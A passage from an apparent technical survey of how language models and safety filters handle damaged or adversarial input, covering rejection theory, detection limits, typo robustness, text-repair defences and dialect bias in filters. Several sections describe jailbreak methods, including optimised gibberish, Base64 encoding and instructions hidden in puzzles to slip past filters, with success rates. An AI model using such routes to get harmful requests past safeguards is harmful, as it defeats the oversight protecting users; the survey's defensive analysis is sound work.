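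A different bound can be much tighter if the training examples include some of every kind of message. If no input is more than five times as likely under Q as under P, a system that rejects 1% of inputs from P rejects at most 5% from Q. For example, suppose the share of messages with typos rises from 10% in training to 50% in use, and nothing else changes. The total variation distance is then 0.4, so the first bound allows 41% rejections, while this one allows only 5%. Training data with a moderate number of typos therefore gives honest users a much stronger guarantee against rejection than data with none.

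### Misread letters, repeated

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on handwriting. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. To imitate a spammer, they took one misread image of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies of it, each with the brightness of a single pixel changed by at most 4 levels out of 256. Half of the 48,000 test images were these copies, and the rest were ordinary letters. A second test set had capital letters instead of the copies.

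The simplified method trains one model to distinguish training images from test images, instead of searching for classifiers that disagree. It rejects any image to which this model assigns a high probability of coming from the test set. In both tests, with a suitable threshold, it rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on the images it accepted.

For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, then a leading method, which decides about each image without looking at the rest of the test set. On the test with capitals, it rejected 46% of the images and misread only 0.8% of those it accepted. On the test with repeated errors, it rejected 24%, hardly more than the 21% it rejected among ordinary letters, and its error rate was 77%. Half of that test set was ordinary letters, so the 77% presumably describes the copies alone. SelectiveNet rejected unfamiliar inputs well, but it accepted most of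 the copies because they looked familiar.

But thousands of near-identical images are easy to notice. An attacker who collected many different errors would be a harder test of the simplified method, which lacks the full algorithm's guarantee.

### Why the guarantee doesn't cover a chat model

Rejectron needs a batch of test inputs before it can reject any of them, while a chat model has to reply to each message as it arrives. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a service could run such a check once a day and flag suspicious inputs for inspection. That would help it block a repeated attack the next day, but the model would already have answered the first day's inputs.

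Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, developed a more practical method related to Rejectron. They point out that Rejectron handles only yes-or-no tasks, needs a training set that grows with the square of the number of examples, and has no safeguard against overfitting. Their method trains new classifiers to match the deployed one on the training data and to disagree with it on new inputs. If disagreeing is much easier on the new inputs than on fresh ordinary ones, the new inputs have probably shifted in a way that matters. The method can detect some shifts from as few as ten inputs, but it tests the batch as a whole, so a chat model couldn't use it to decide which of the ten messages to decline.

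PQ learning also assumes that an input has the same right answer in training and in use. The question "Who is the prime minister?" breaks this assumption because its answer changes over time. Most questions put to chat models also have many acceptable answers, which can change the theoretical results. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that every learnable classification task has either a defence that withstands every attacker with much less computing power or an attack that defeats every defender with much less. Under cryptographic assumptions, they also construct a task with many valid answers that has neither when the gap in computing power is somewhat smaller. In that task, a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can do better than any defence that relies on a fixed model. The task is artificial,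 but the result gives some theoretical support for examining suspicious messages more closely instead of applying a fixed filter to all messages.

The assumption of a simple class is even harder to meet. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, lowering the limit above to 1% would take about 800 billion labelled examples and as many unlabelled test inputs. A large language model has billions of parameters, and nobody has shown that its behaviour fits any class simple enough for the limit to be useful. Later research has mostly made PQ learning faster without extending it to much richer classes. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives an algorithm that relies on a weaker kind of learner. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) presents the first efficient end-to-end algorithms for some basic classes, such as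 halfspaces, which separate two labels with a flat boundary.

Finally, the strongest guarantees require some rule in the class to be right every time. Suppose the best rule is wrong on up to 2% of both training and test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no algorithm can then guarantee both an error rate below 5% on the test inputs and a rejection rate below 5% on ordinary ones. The general limit is $\sqrt{\eta/8}$ for a best error rate of $\eta$.

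### Inputs that arrive one at a time

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a batch. In its model, inputs arrive one by one. Clean inputs come from a fixed distribution, and an attacker can insert any number of others. The learner answers or abstains, then learns the right answer. Every wrong answer counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the input was clean. The learner never finds out which inputs the attacker inserted.

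Their simplest example is a threshold on a line, where the right answer is "no" below some unknown number and "yes" at or above it. Suppose the highest known "no" is 0.40 and the lowest known "yes" is 0.55. The learner answers outside this gap, where it can't be wrong, and abstains inside it. If it had to answer every input, an attacker could keep choosing inputs inside the gap and cause mistakes indefinitely.

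The learner makes no mistakes, and it seldom abstains on clean inputs. After $n$ clean inputs, the newest can fall in the gap only if it is closer to the threshold than all the others on its side. At most two of the $n$ inputs can be the closest on their side, and clean inputs arrive in random order, so the chance that the newest is one of them is at most $2/n$. Adding this up over a million clean inputs gives at most about 28 abstentions on average. The attacker can't raise this number, because each inserted input either falls outside the gap or narrows it.

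For more complicated classes, a learner that abstained whenever it had any doubt would abstain far too often, so Goel and colleagues' algorithm sometimes guesses. It calculates how much uncertainty would remain if the answer were "yes" and if it were "no". If a lot would remain in both cases, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave more uncertainty, so that a mistake eliminates many candidate rules at once. The learner must know the distribution of clean inputs to do this.

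*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improves the result. For a class of VC dimension 1 and a million inputs, its learner makes at most 48 mistakes and abstains on at most two clean inputs on average, no matter how many inputs the attacker inserts. The limit on mistakes grows in proportion to the VC dimension, whereas Goel and colleagues' limit grew with its square.

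A real service wouldn't know its clean distribution exactly, since its past messages may already include attacks. Goel and colleagues could handle an unknown distribution only for a few kinds of class. The thesis *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) corrects parts of their argument. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension. It also showed that when the learner doesn't know the distribution, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, an attacker can force an average of either $T^\alpha/32$ mistakes or $T^{1-\alpha}/2$ abstentions on clean inputs over $T$ inputs. This is true even for some classes of VC dimension 1. With a million inputs, a learner that averages fewer than 48 mistakes must decline more than 300 clean inputs on average against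 some attacker, compared with two if it knows the distribution.

Blanchard and colleagues' latest algorithms match this trade-off apart from constant factors, but only if the attacker chooses all the inputs in advance. Real attackers adapt to what works, and against them the guarantee covers only certain classes, such as linear classifiers, and contains large extra terms. For a linear classifier with two features and a million inputs, one of these terms is about 16 million, so the bound is useless until the stream is far longer.

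This line of work solves the problem of the batch but still requires a fixed target, a simple class, and feedback on right answers, which a chat service seldom gets. Some versions need feedback only when the learner has answered, but somebody still has to check those answers. The theory also does not penalize abstention on any input outside the clean distribution. An honest message with an unusual kind of damage could be one of those inputs, and declining it would leave the sender without an answer.

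### Detecting small changes is nearly as hard as correcting them

An attacker may also change only a few characters of an ordinary message. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that if computing time doesn't matter, noticing such a change is only slightly easier than working out what the message originally said.

In Tramèr's terms, a detector is a classifier that can also reject. It is robust to changes of size $\epsilon$ on a message $x$ if it answers $x$ itself correctly and, for every version of $x$ within distance $\epsilon$, either gives the same correct answer or rejects. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects these messages and is robust to changes of size $\epsilon/2$:

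1. Run the detector on the received message $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts it, give the detector's answer.
2. If the detector rejects it, search the messages within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and give the detector's answer to that message.

To prove that this works, suppose that the sender wrote $x$ and that $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of it. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its answer is right, because $\hat{x}$ is well within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the search is certain to find something, because $x$ itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different message $x'$ first. But then

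$$
d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon,
$$

so the detector, which accepted $x'$, must have given it the right answer for $x$. The classifier therefore gives the right answer without necessarily recovering the original message.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the only valid groups are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two errors in a group, because two errors can't turn one valid group into the other. It can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid group.

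### Two edits detected, one corrected

The proof works for any distance measure in which going from A to C through B is never shorter than going directly. Edit distance qualifies because the edits that turn A into B, followed by those that turn B into C, also turn A into C. A detector that handles any two edits therefore yields a classifier that gives the right answer despite any one edit.

Suppose someone sends "What is thr capital of France?" and the detector rejects it. The search tries every string one edit away and may find "What is the capital of France?", but it might find "What is thy capital of France?" first. That string is also one edit from the intended question, so if the detector accepts it, the answer must still be Paris.

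The search can be manageable for short messages. With 27 symbols (26 letters and a space), a 20-character message has 20 possible deletions, $20 \times 26 = 520$ substitutions and $21 \times 27 = 567$ insertions, or 1,107 candidates before removing duplicates. Allowing two edits raises the count to over a million, and allowing every Unicode character raises even the one-edit count to about six million. Tramèr calls the construction inefficient, mainly with images in mind, where the search is much harder. Practical spelling correction also looks for nearby text, but it doesn't have to try every possibility.

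Developers can use the theorem to check claims about detectors. In Brom's experiments, the worst single typo changed the fine-tuned Laya model's decision on 27.5% of short Portuguese commands. Suppose someone announces a detector for the same commands that is robust to any two edits on 90% of them. By the theorem, searching one edit away would then give a classifier that gets 90% right despite the worst single edit. The comparison is rough, since Brom counted a swap of two letters as one typo, but the developer could run the search to find out whether the claimed robustness is real.

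Sometimes no such detector can exist. The questions "What is 16 + 5?" and "What is 17 + 5?" are one edit apart and have different answers. To be robust to one edit on both, a detector would have to answer 22 to the second question in case it is unaltered, but answer 21 or reject it in case it is an altered version of the first, and it can't do both. The same is true of the sentences about Tom and Tim in Nguyen and Chen's example.

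### What the theorem says about published detectors

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors of altered images. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that researchers had built, though none of the 12 papers claimed such a breakthrough. One detector's results on small photographs implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes for which the best known classifier achieved 30%.

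The theorem doesn't prove that these results were wrong, because the implied classifiers might need an impossibly long search. Tramèr still doubts them, because the robustness of image classifiers seems to depend more on data than on computing power. Most of the papers also tested only fixed attacks that didn't adapt to the detector, and later attacks broke several of the detectors. For defences with mathematically proven robustness, the figures fit the theorem well. One classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% against changes of a certain size, and a detector had 37% against changes twice as large.

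A strong result for a text detector might be less suspicious, because it is feasible to search the texts within one or two edits of a short message. But the warning about fixed attacks also applies to text.

### What remains possible

The theorem covers small changes that leave the right answer the same, so it doesn't rule out filters for grossly abnormal text. The Base64 version of the France question is dozens of edits from the original. Many unrelated questions in plain English are also within that distance, and no detector could be robust to all of them. But a filter that rejects Base64 only has to recognise one kind of distant string, and its success doesn't imply that anyone can build an extraordinarily robust classifier. A characters-per-token filter can therefore be nearly perfect on encoded English without contradicting Tramèr's result.

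Attackers can also avoid grossly abnormal text. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, no filter much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. In their construction, the prompt hides an instruction inside a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve but the filter doesn't. They acknowledge that the models in the proof are contrived, so the result doesn't show that filters must fail on any particular chat model, but it does rule out a fast filter that is guaranteed to work for every model.

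## Reading and repairing damaged text instead of declining it

Developers can't count on a fast filter to tell hostile senders from honest ones, so much depends on how well the model can read damaged text. If it recovers the intended words, it can help an honest sender, and the system can judge a hostile sender by what they ask for.

### How much damage a model can read through

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence in *Unnatural Error Correction* that GPT-4 can repair badly scrambled text. They scrambled the letters within words in sentences from recent news, which the models they tested were unlikely to have memorised, and asked the models to restore the originals. They used edit distance to calculate a recovery rate. If a scrambled sentence is 100 edits from the original and the restored one is 5 edits away, the recovery rate is 95%. GPT-4 scored above 95% even when all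 the letters in every word were in random order. Other leading models came fairly close when the first and last letters stayed in place, but did much worse when all the letters were scrambled.

GPT-4 could also use scrambled text to answer questions. Cao and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0% is the model's accuracy when random letters replace the words and 100% is its accuracy with clean text. With every word scrambled, GPT-4 scored 87.8%. On a set of maths word problems, scrambling the whole question except its digits lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 66.9% to 64.2% and GPT-3.5's from 52.8% to 29.9%.

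*Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tests harsher damage on GSM8K maths problems. Its typo method deletes one letter in each chosen word, replaces one, swaps two and inserts one. Its shuffling method puts all the letters of a word in random order, so "How many bolts in total" becomes "wHo amny lotbs in ttlao". Both methods leave digits and very short words alone. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-30B when it answered without reasoning first. The model solved 94.1% of the undamaged problems.

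| Share of words damaged | Four typos in each | Letters shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48.2% | 71.6% |
| 50% | 29.5% | 60.5% |
| 70% | 12.2% | 51.3% |
| 100% | 1.1% | 40.7% |

The model read shuffled words better than mistyped ones, although shuffled words look worse to a person. Shuffling keeps every letter, while deleting or replacing letters loses some, which is probably much of the reason. Consistent with this, deletion did the most harm and insertion the least when Zhuo and colleagues tested the four kinds of typo separately. With 30% of words damaged, reasoning before answering raised accuracy to 61.6% for typos and 81.5% for shuffled letters.

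Zhuo and colleagues also inserted one, two or three invisible characters after every visible one:

| Model | Clean | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8% | 66.3% | 34.3% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
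| Qwen3-30B | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Scores are within three points of each other on clean text, but they range from 10% to 88.5% when the text has one invisible character for every visible one. Damage this heavy rarely happens by accident. Text copied from a web page may contain a few invisible characters, often all of one kind, and repetition makes them easier to ignore. Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of problems when the inserted characters were identical, but only 2.2% when they came from the full set of 256.

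### How models do it

Broken-up tokens cause surprisingly little of the difficulty. When Zhuo and colleagues gave models clean problems with every character as a separate token, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.4% for Qwen3-30B and from 93.6% to 88.3% for Llama-3.1-70B. Splitting words at random points lowered each model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Llama solved only 10% of the problems with invisible characters, so it must have struggled mainly to ignore the extra characters, not to assemble words from single letters.

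Models sometimes deal with the extra characters by writing out a clean copy of the problem. Without help, Llama made no attempt at this in about 95% of its responses to the lightest invisible damage. When the prompt told it to remove the meaningless characters, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 16.2%, and a worked example raised it to 50.8%. With that example, Llama solved about 80% of the problems it copied correctly and 22% of those it copied wrongly.

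Models also filter out some of the noise internally. Zhuo and colleagues found attention heads (parts of the model that select which earlier tokens to draw on) that focus mostly on the visible characters. This filtering gets worse as the text gets longer. In problems with one invisible character per visible one, adding irrelevant background before the problem reduced Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 43.4% to as low as 5.2%. Background didn't reduce accuracy on most of the mistyped or shuffled problems, but when every word was shuffled, accuracy fell from 40.7% to about 1%. Success on short questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a long damaged document.

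A model can also guess a word from its context without reading the letters correctly. This is risky for names, part numbers and quantities, because many of them fit the same sentence. *Close or Cloze?* (Moffett and Dhingra, 2025) separates reading from guessing by testing how well models restore damaged words with and without the surrounding text. The nine kinds of damage changed how words sound, how people type them or how they look. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 matched or beat people, while the open models Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon did worse, especially when the damage was visual. The open models' success without context correlated with their success in context, so they were probably not relying on context alone.

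When scrambled letters could spell more than one word, context usually shows which was meant. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted the words in the British National Corpus that become indistinguishable when scrambled. Only 0.12% of the vocabulary is ambiguous if the first and last letters stay in place, as with "form" and "from", and 1.27% if all letters can move, as with "listen" and "silent". They then hid each ambiguous word in its original sentence and had BERT, a small language model from 2018, choose between the candidates. It chose correctly about 97% of the time in both cases.

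These shares of the vocabulary understate the problem, because some of the ambiguous words are very common. The corpus has about 100 million words, and Sperduti and Moreo's test covered about 2.6 million occurrences of ambiguous words with the outer letters fixed and 36 million with all letters free. At BERT's error rates, a reader would get about one word in 1,100 wrong in the first case and one in 90 in the second, even with the rest of each sentence clean, as it was for BERT. A current model would presumably do better, but one wrong word in a fully scrambled paragraph would not be surprising.

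### Where reading fails

Ordinary typing errors also cause failures, particularly in smaller models. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a program that imitates human typing errors in twelve languages. It uses each language's keyboard layout, puts more errors in longer words and leaves numbers unchanged. The researchers tested 18 versions of open models with about 1 to 13 billion parameters at typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%.

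The results depended heavily on the task. When text was damaged at a rate of 10%, Qwen models judged whether one sentence follows from another almost as well as they did on clean text. On maths problems, their accuracy fell from about 40% on clean text to 27% at the highest rate of damage. Training the models to follow instructions improved their scores but didn't make them more robust, and neither did adding more worked examples to the prompt.

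The effect of typos also varied by language. For Gemma models, a typo rate of 10% lowered the average score by 11.9% in Russian, 10.6% in Bengali and 1.5% in German, while the English score rose slightly. For Qwen models, the Bengali score fell by 17.5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle typos better in languages with plenty of training data and a Latin script, though Gemma's score did not fall in Greek, which doesn't use the Latin script.

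Tests with random typos can exaggerate the danger. When 70% of words contained errors, Gemma-3-4B solved 38.8% of maths problems if MulTypo generated the errors but only 12.0% if they were random. But when Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) searched for the most damaging edits, a single-character edit lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 38.6%.

An error in an instruction can do more harm than an error in a question. A company might use one instruction, such as "classify this review as positive or negative", for thousands of texts, and a misreading would affect all of them. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, searched for damaging edits to such instructions. Across two small models and three classification tasks, changing characters lowered accuracy by 7.7% on average, and replacing words with similar ones lowered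 it by 17.4%.

Developers can't assume that one model's tolerance for damaged text applies to another. Tao and colleagues compared how far the predictions of 18 language models moved as damage increased. The models' results had a spread of 2.0% around the average when words were missing and 4.8% when characters were wrong. For nine embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for similarity search, the spread was 2.2% with missing words and 14.2% with wrong characters. Tao and colleagues attribute the larger spread under wrong characters to the tokenizers, which split misspelled words differently. Among embedding models that shared a tokenizer, that spread fell to 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another.

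This explanation seems to conflict with Zhuo and colleagues' finding that odd token boundaries barely affect large models. But Zhuo and colleagues changed only the boundaries, while Tao and colleagues also replaced characters, so the input had both unfamiliar tokens and lost letters. The embedding models were also much smaller, with at most 335 million parameters. Tokenizers may therefore explain the differences between small search models better than those between large chat models.

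Accuracy on clean text is also a poor guide to how well a model handles typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 open models on short user commands. Qwen2-7B was the most accurate on clean text, but typos reduced its accuracy by nearly nine times as much as they reduced Qwen2.5-7B's. This ratio is rough because the typo test used only one random set of errors in 500 commands.

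These experiments mostly used small or older models, and none used the leading models of late 2026. Even GPT-5.4 was less accurate when its input contained typos, as Zhu and colleagues found earlier that year. Models now read damaged text much better than GPT-3.5 did, but not yet well enough to make repair unnecessary.

### Cleaning up characters

Unicode often has several codes for what a reader would call the same character. Normalisation looks up each character in a fixed table and replaces it with a standard version, which takes almost no computing time. One form, NFKC, turns full-width letters, which Japanese keyboards can produce, into ordinary ones, so "Ｐａｒｉｓ" becomes "Paris". NFKC doesn't change Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones or zero-width characters, so the system has to handle those separately.

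The model itself may gain little from normalisation. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026), average accuracy was 60.9% on the original text and 61.0% with full-width characters. Filters and search programs that compare strings exactly have more to gain. But deleting invisible characters can help the model a great deal. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests, a few lines of ordinary code could have exactly restored every test problem that contained invisible characters, while the best prompt for Llama recovered only about half of the lost accuracy.

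Even these simple steps can destroy meaning. NFKC turns 2⁵ into 25, and "1½ cups of flour" into "11⁄2 cups of flour". Invisible characters carry information in Japanese as well as Farsi. In Japanese, one of them can select the form of a character that a family uses in its name. A program should delete invisible characters only where they have no function in the language of the text.

### Correcting spelling

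A spelling corrector takes in a word that looks wrong and returns the most likely intended word. The standard method considers how often people write each candidate and how easily it could have turned into what arrived. For a received word $x$, it picks the word $w$ with the highest value of

$$
P(x \mid w)\,P(w \mid \text{context}).
$$

Suppose a message mentions someone called "Jhon". With invented figures, "John" might have a probability of 1 in 1,000 in this context, and a typist might turn it into "Jhon" once in 1,000 times, for a combined probability of 1 in a million. If "Jhon" itself has a probability of 1 in 100 million, the corrector calculates that "John" is about 100 times more likely. But Jhon is a common first name in Colombia, so a corrector that uses worldwide frequencies would keep changing some people's names.

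A corrector that checks only for words missing from its dictionary uses very little computing power but misses errors that produce another real word, such as "form" for "from". *perturber* (2026), a service for testing models on altered text, includes dropped apostrophes partly because they turn "it's" into "its".

A language model can correct such errors because it takes the whole sentence into account. Agrawal and colleagues gave the model a few examples and had it rewrite a damaged instruction before using it. This cut the average performance loss from 7.7% to 1.6% when characters had been changed, with a negligible effect on clean instructions. When whole words had been replaced, the loss fell only from 17.4% to 13.0%, because a wrong but correctly spelled word is hard to detect. The method requires at least one more use of the model, but a developer can correct a fixed instruction once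 and reuse it.

Agrawal and colleagues also tried replacing important words with alternatives that lowered the text's perplexity, making it more predictable, but the most predictable wording often isn't what the sender meant. The loss rose to 11.0% for changed characters and 18.2% for replaced words.

Correction is harmful when the error is the subject of the message. "Is it 'seperate' or 'separate'?" becomes a question about two identical words, and a programmer who asks why `pritn("hello")` fails may be told that the code is fine. Changing one character of an order number could also bring up another customer's order. A corrector should leave quotations, code, numbers and identifiers alone. The system can also keep the original and show the model both versions, which roughly doubles the input.

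Repairing damaged text may be most useful for search. Tao and colleagues expect it to help embedding models more than chat models, whose performance drops less when characters are wrong. A service could use the corrected text to find relevant documents and give the chat model the sender's original text.

### Paraphrasing

A paraphraser is a second language model that rewords the whole message. Jain and colleagues used one on harmful requests containing optimised gibberish, expecting it to keep the request and drop the gibberish. The next table shows how often the attacks succeeded. It also includes retokenisation, which keeps the characters but divides them into different tokens.

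| Model | Request with gibberish | Gibberish, paraphrased | Gibberish, retokenised | Plain request | Plain request, retokenised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 52% | 5–6% | 11% |
| Guanaco-7B | 95–96% | 33% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | not reported | 95% | not reported |
| Falcon-7B | 70% | not reported | 78% | 78% | 73% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the attack's advantage against Vicuna and Guanaco. In one example, the paraphraser rewrote a hacking request that contained gibberish as a clear request to breach a protected network, which Vicuna refused. Paraphrasing could do little for Alpaca because it complied with 95% of harmful requests in plain English. Alpaca's results improved slightly because the paraphraser sometimes refused to rewrite the request.

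Paraphrasing also made answers worse for honest users. On the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval, quality fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Sometimes the paraphraser answered the instruction instead of rewriting it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues also limited paraphrases to 100 tokens, which is too short for a long message. The paraphraser was GPT-3.5, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes.

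If the system paraphrases only the 9% of ordinary prompts that Jain and colleagues' windowed filter flags, and each of those loses 10% in quality, the average loss across ordinary prompts is only 0.9%. But the loss would fall entirely on the users whose prompts are flagged, and paraphrasing may harm those prompts more than most because they are more likely to contain code or unusual names. If a user pastes a verse and asks how many syllables it has, the paraphraser may reword the verse before the model counts them. It may also alter a code string that has to stay exact.

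An attacker who knows the paraphraser can also target it. Jain and colleagues found an input that made their paraphraser, Llama-2-7B, reproduce ten tokens of gibberish exactly. This was harder without access to the paraphraser, but they did not establish how much harder.

### Splitting the text into different tokens

Retokenisation leaves the text unchanged, but the tokenizer skips some of its merges at random. "Studying" might become "study" and "ing" instead of one token. The idea is that optimised gibberish depends on an exact sequence of tokens, while ordinary words remain readable when split. The method needs no second model, but the main model has more tokens to process.

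With 40% of merges skipped, the attacks on Vicuna still succeeded 52% of the time, so retokenisation was much weaker than paraphrasing. It also raised Vicuna's rate of compliance with plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to refuse harmful requests with normal tokens, and refused less reliably when the tokens changed. They suggest including text split this way in training.

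Ordinary answers also got worse. Vicuna's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 54.4% to 47.6%, and Guanaco's fell from 53.2% to 48.9%. Random splits barely affected the newer models that Zhuo and colleagues tested, though those tests used maths problems and did not skip merges in this way. A developer of a current model should therefore worry more about whether it still refuses harmful requests than about whether it understands the text.

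Retokenisation preserves every character of an exact code string, but the model may still fail to interpret the input. When Jain and colleagues skipped 80% of token merges in one harmful request that contained gibberish, Vicuna replied that it wasn't sure what the user was asking.

### Stating the interpretation and asking the sender

The model can also answer the damaged text as it stands and briefly state how it read the text, such as "Reading the quantity as 16 eggs". The statement has to mention the doubtful part. "Taking this as an invoice from March" doesn't help a user whose invoice total was misread. A statement can also mislead if the model silently corrects what it quotes. If a user asks about the misspelled command `pritn` and the model replies "You're asking about `print`", it has misread the question, although the user can at least see the mistake.

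The model can send the damaged passage back to the sender with a question, and the sender replies with a new version. This takes one more turn, but it is the only one of these repairs that can recover information missing from the text.

The wording of the model's question affects the answer it gets. "Did you mean 16 eggs?" invites a quick yes from someone who hasn't checked, while "Is it 16 eggs or 61?" makes the sender check. For an order number, asking the sender to copy it again is safer than offering a guess. Some senders can't answer because they are forwarding someone else's text, and a wrong guess from them would replace an obvious gap with a plausible error.

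### When repair makes a harmful request readable

The main objection to repair is that it may help attackers. If someone sends an encoded dangerous request and the system translates it into plain English, a model too weak to decode the original could now act on the request.

Once damaged text is repaired, the system can judge it by its content. Safety training also usually works best on requests in plain English. Jain and colleagues' results for Vicuna support this, since paraphrased attacks succeeded no more often than plain requests. If the model could already decode the text, repair gives it no new information but lets a filter check the request. Moffett and Dhingra found that open models that were poor at restoring words were also worse at recognising damaged text as hateful, offensive or toxic. Running the text through a small model trained to restore visually altered words first reduced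 the problem.

This reply depends on the system refusing harmful requests once they are readable. Alpaca didn't refuse them, so decoding a request would only make it easier for the model to comply. Repair can be safe for such a model only if the developer adds a separate filter that works on plain text.

The filter and the model must also receive the same text. If a program decodes a message for the filter but passes the original to the model, the model may interpret it differently, so the filter may approve a recipe while the model answers something else. A filter also can't check a repair that the model makes internally. When problems contained invisible characters, Llama rarely wrote out a clean copy, so a filter would usually have had no repaired text to check. The safest order is to repair the text, check the result and then give the model exactly what the filter approved. For questions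 about spelling or code, where the model also needs the original, the system should check the answer too.

One round of repair may not be enough, because decoded text can contain more encoded text. Agrawal and colleagues' method rewrites an instruction repeatedly until the text stops changing, up to a limit of five rounds. A safety check could do the same. If part of the message is still unreadable at the limit, the system hasn't checked its content, so the model shouldn't act on it.

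When a request is borderline, its encoding is evidence about the sender, and cleaning up the text hides that evidence. The repair program can therefore pass on a short note that the request arrived in Base64.

When damaged text has both a harmless and a dangerous reading, the model can ask whether the sender meant the harmless one. An attacker may lie and say yes, but if the model then answers only the harmless question, that answer is all the attacker gets.

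## Who is turned away when unusual input is declined

Even a system that repairs text well will sometimes decline a message from an honest sender. These mistakes mostly affect people whose everyday writing is unusual, many of whom can't easily send a cleaner version.

| Sender | What might arrive | Could they send a cleaner version? |
|---|---|---|
| Dyslexic writer | I recieved the worng perscription | Perhaps, if somebody points out the errors |
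| Person with a hand tremor | cann youu chek my appointmnet | Retyping may add new errors |
| Learner of English | I am suffer of the stomac since tree days | Not without knowing the standard spelling |
| Scots speaker | Ma wean's no been well since Monday | There is no mistake to correct ("wean" means child) |
| Hindi speaker using Latin letters | mujhe do din se bukhar hai ("I have had a fever for two days") | Only with a Hindi keyboard and practice in using it |
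| Programmer | A block of Base64 from an error log | No, because the exact characters matter |
| Chemist | CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O (aspirin) | No, because this is a standard notation |
| Person forwarding a scanned letter | Your appo1ntment is on l2 May | Only if the original is legible |
| Doctor dictating notes | The patient has a cute bronchitis | Yes, by checking the text or repeating it |

The dictated sentence contains only correctly spelled words, so a character filter wouldn't flag it. In other scripts, scanners confuse letters that look alike, such as घ (gha) and ध (dha) in the script used for Hindi, while speech recognition confuses similar sounds (Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya, 2024, *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?*). People learning a language make both kinds of mistake.

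A ban on invisible characters would reject correct writing. The Persian for "I want", می‌خواهم, has an invisible non-joiner after its prefix. Many people leave it out, but standard spelling requires it, so a system that declined every message with an invisible character would turn away careful Persian writers more often than careless ones. Deleting the characters can also corrupt the text. The Bengali word for computer memory, র‍্যাম ("RAM"), needs an invisible joiner, and without it the first consonant becomes a mark above the next one. The emoji of a woman at a computer, 👩‍💻, also needs a joiner, which combines a woman and a laptop into one picture.

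### How filters treat different writers

Filters can penalise a way of writing even when it contains no mistakes. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters that screen requests to image generators. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts from standard American English into each of five other varieties of English. NSFW-T, an open filter, flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. One harmless prompt described a photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it. Its toxicity score was 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English, above the 0.5 needed for a flag.

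The bias varied by dialect and filter. NSFW-T flagged about as many harmless prompts in Indian English as in standard English, but only about half as many in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation filter rarely flagged harmless prompts in standard English. It caught 30.0% of harmful prompts in standard English, but only 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. A filter that reacts to form can therefore flag harmless prompts from honest dialect speakers and also let more harmful requests through.

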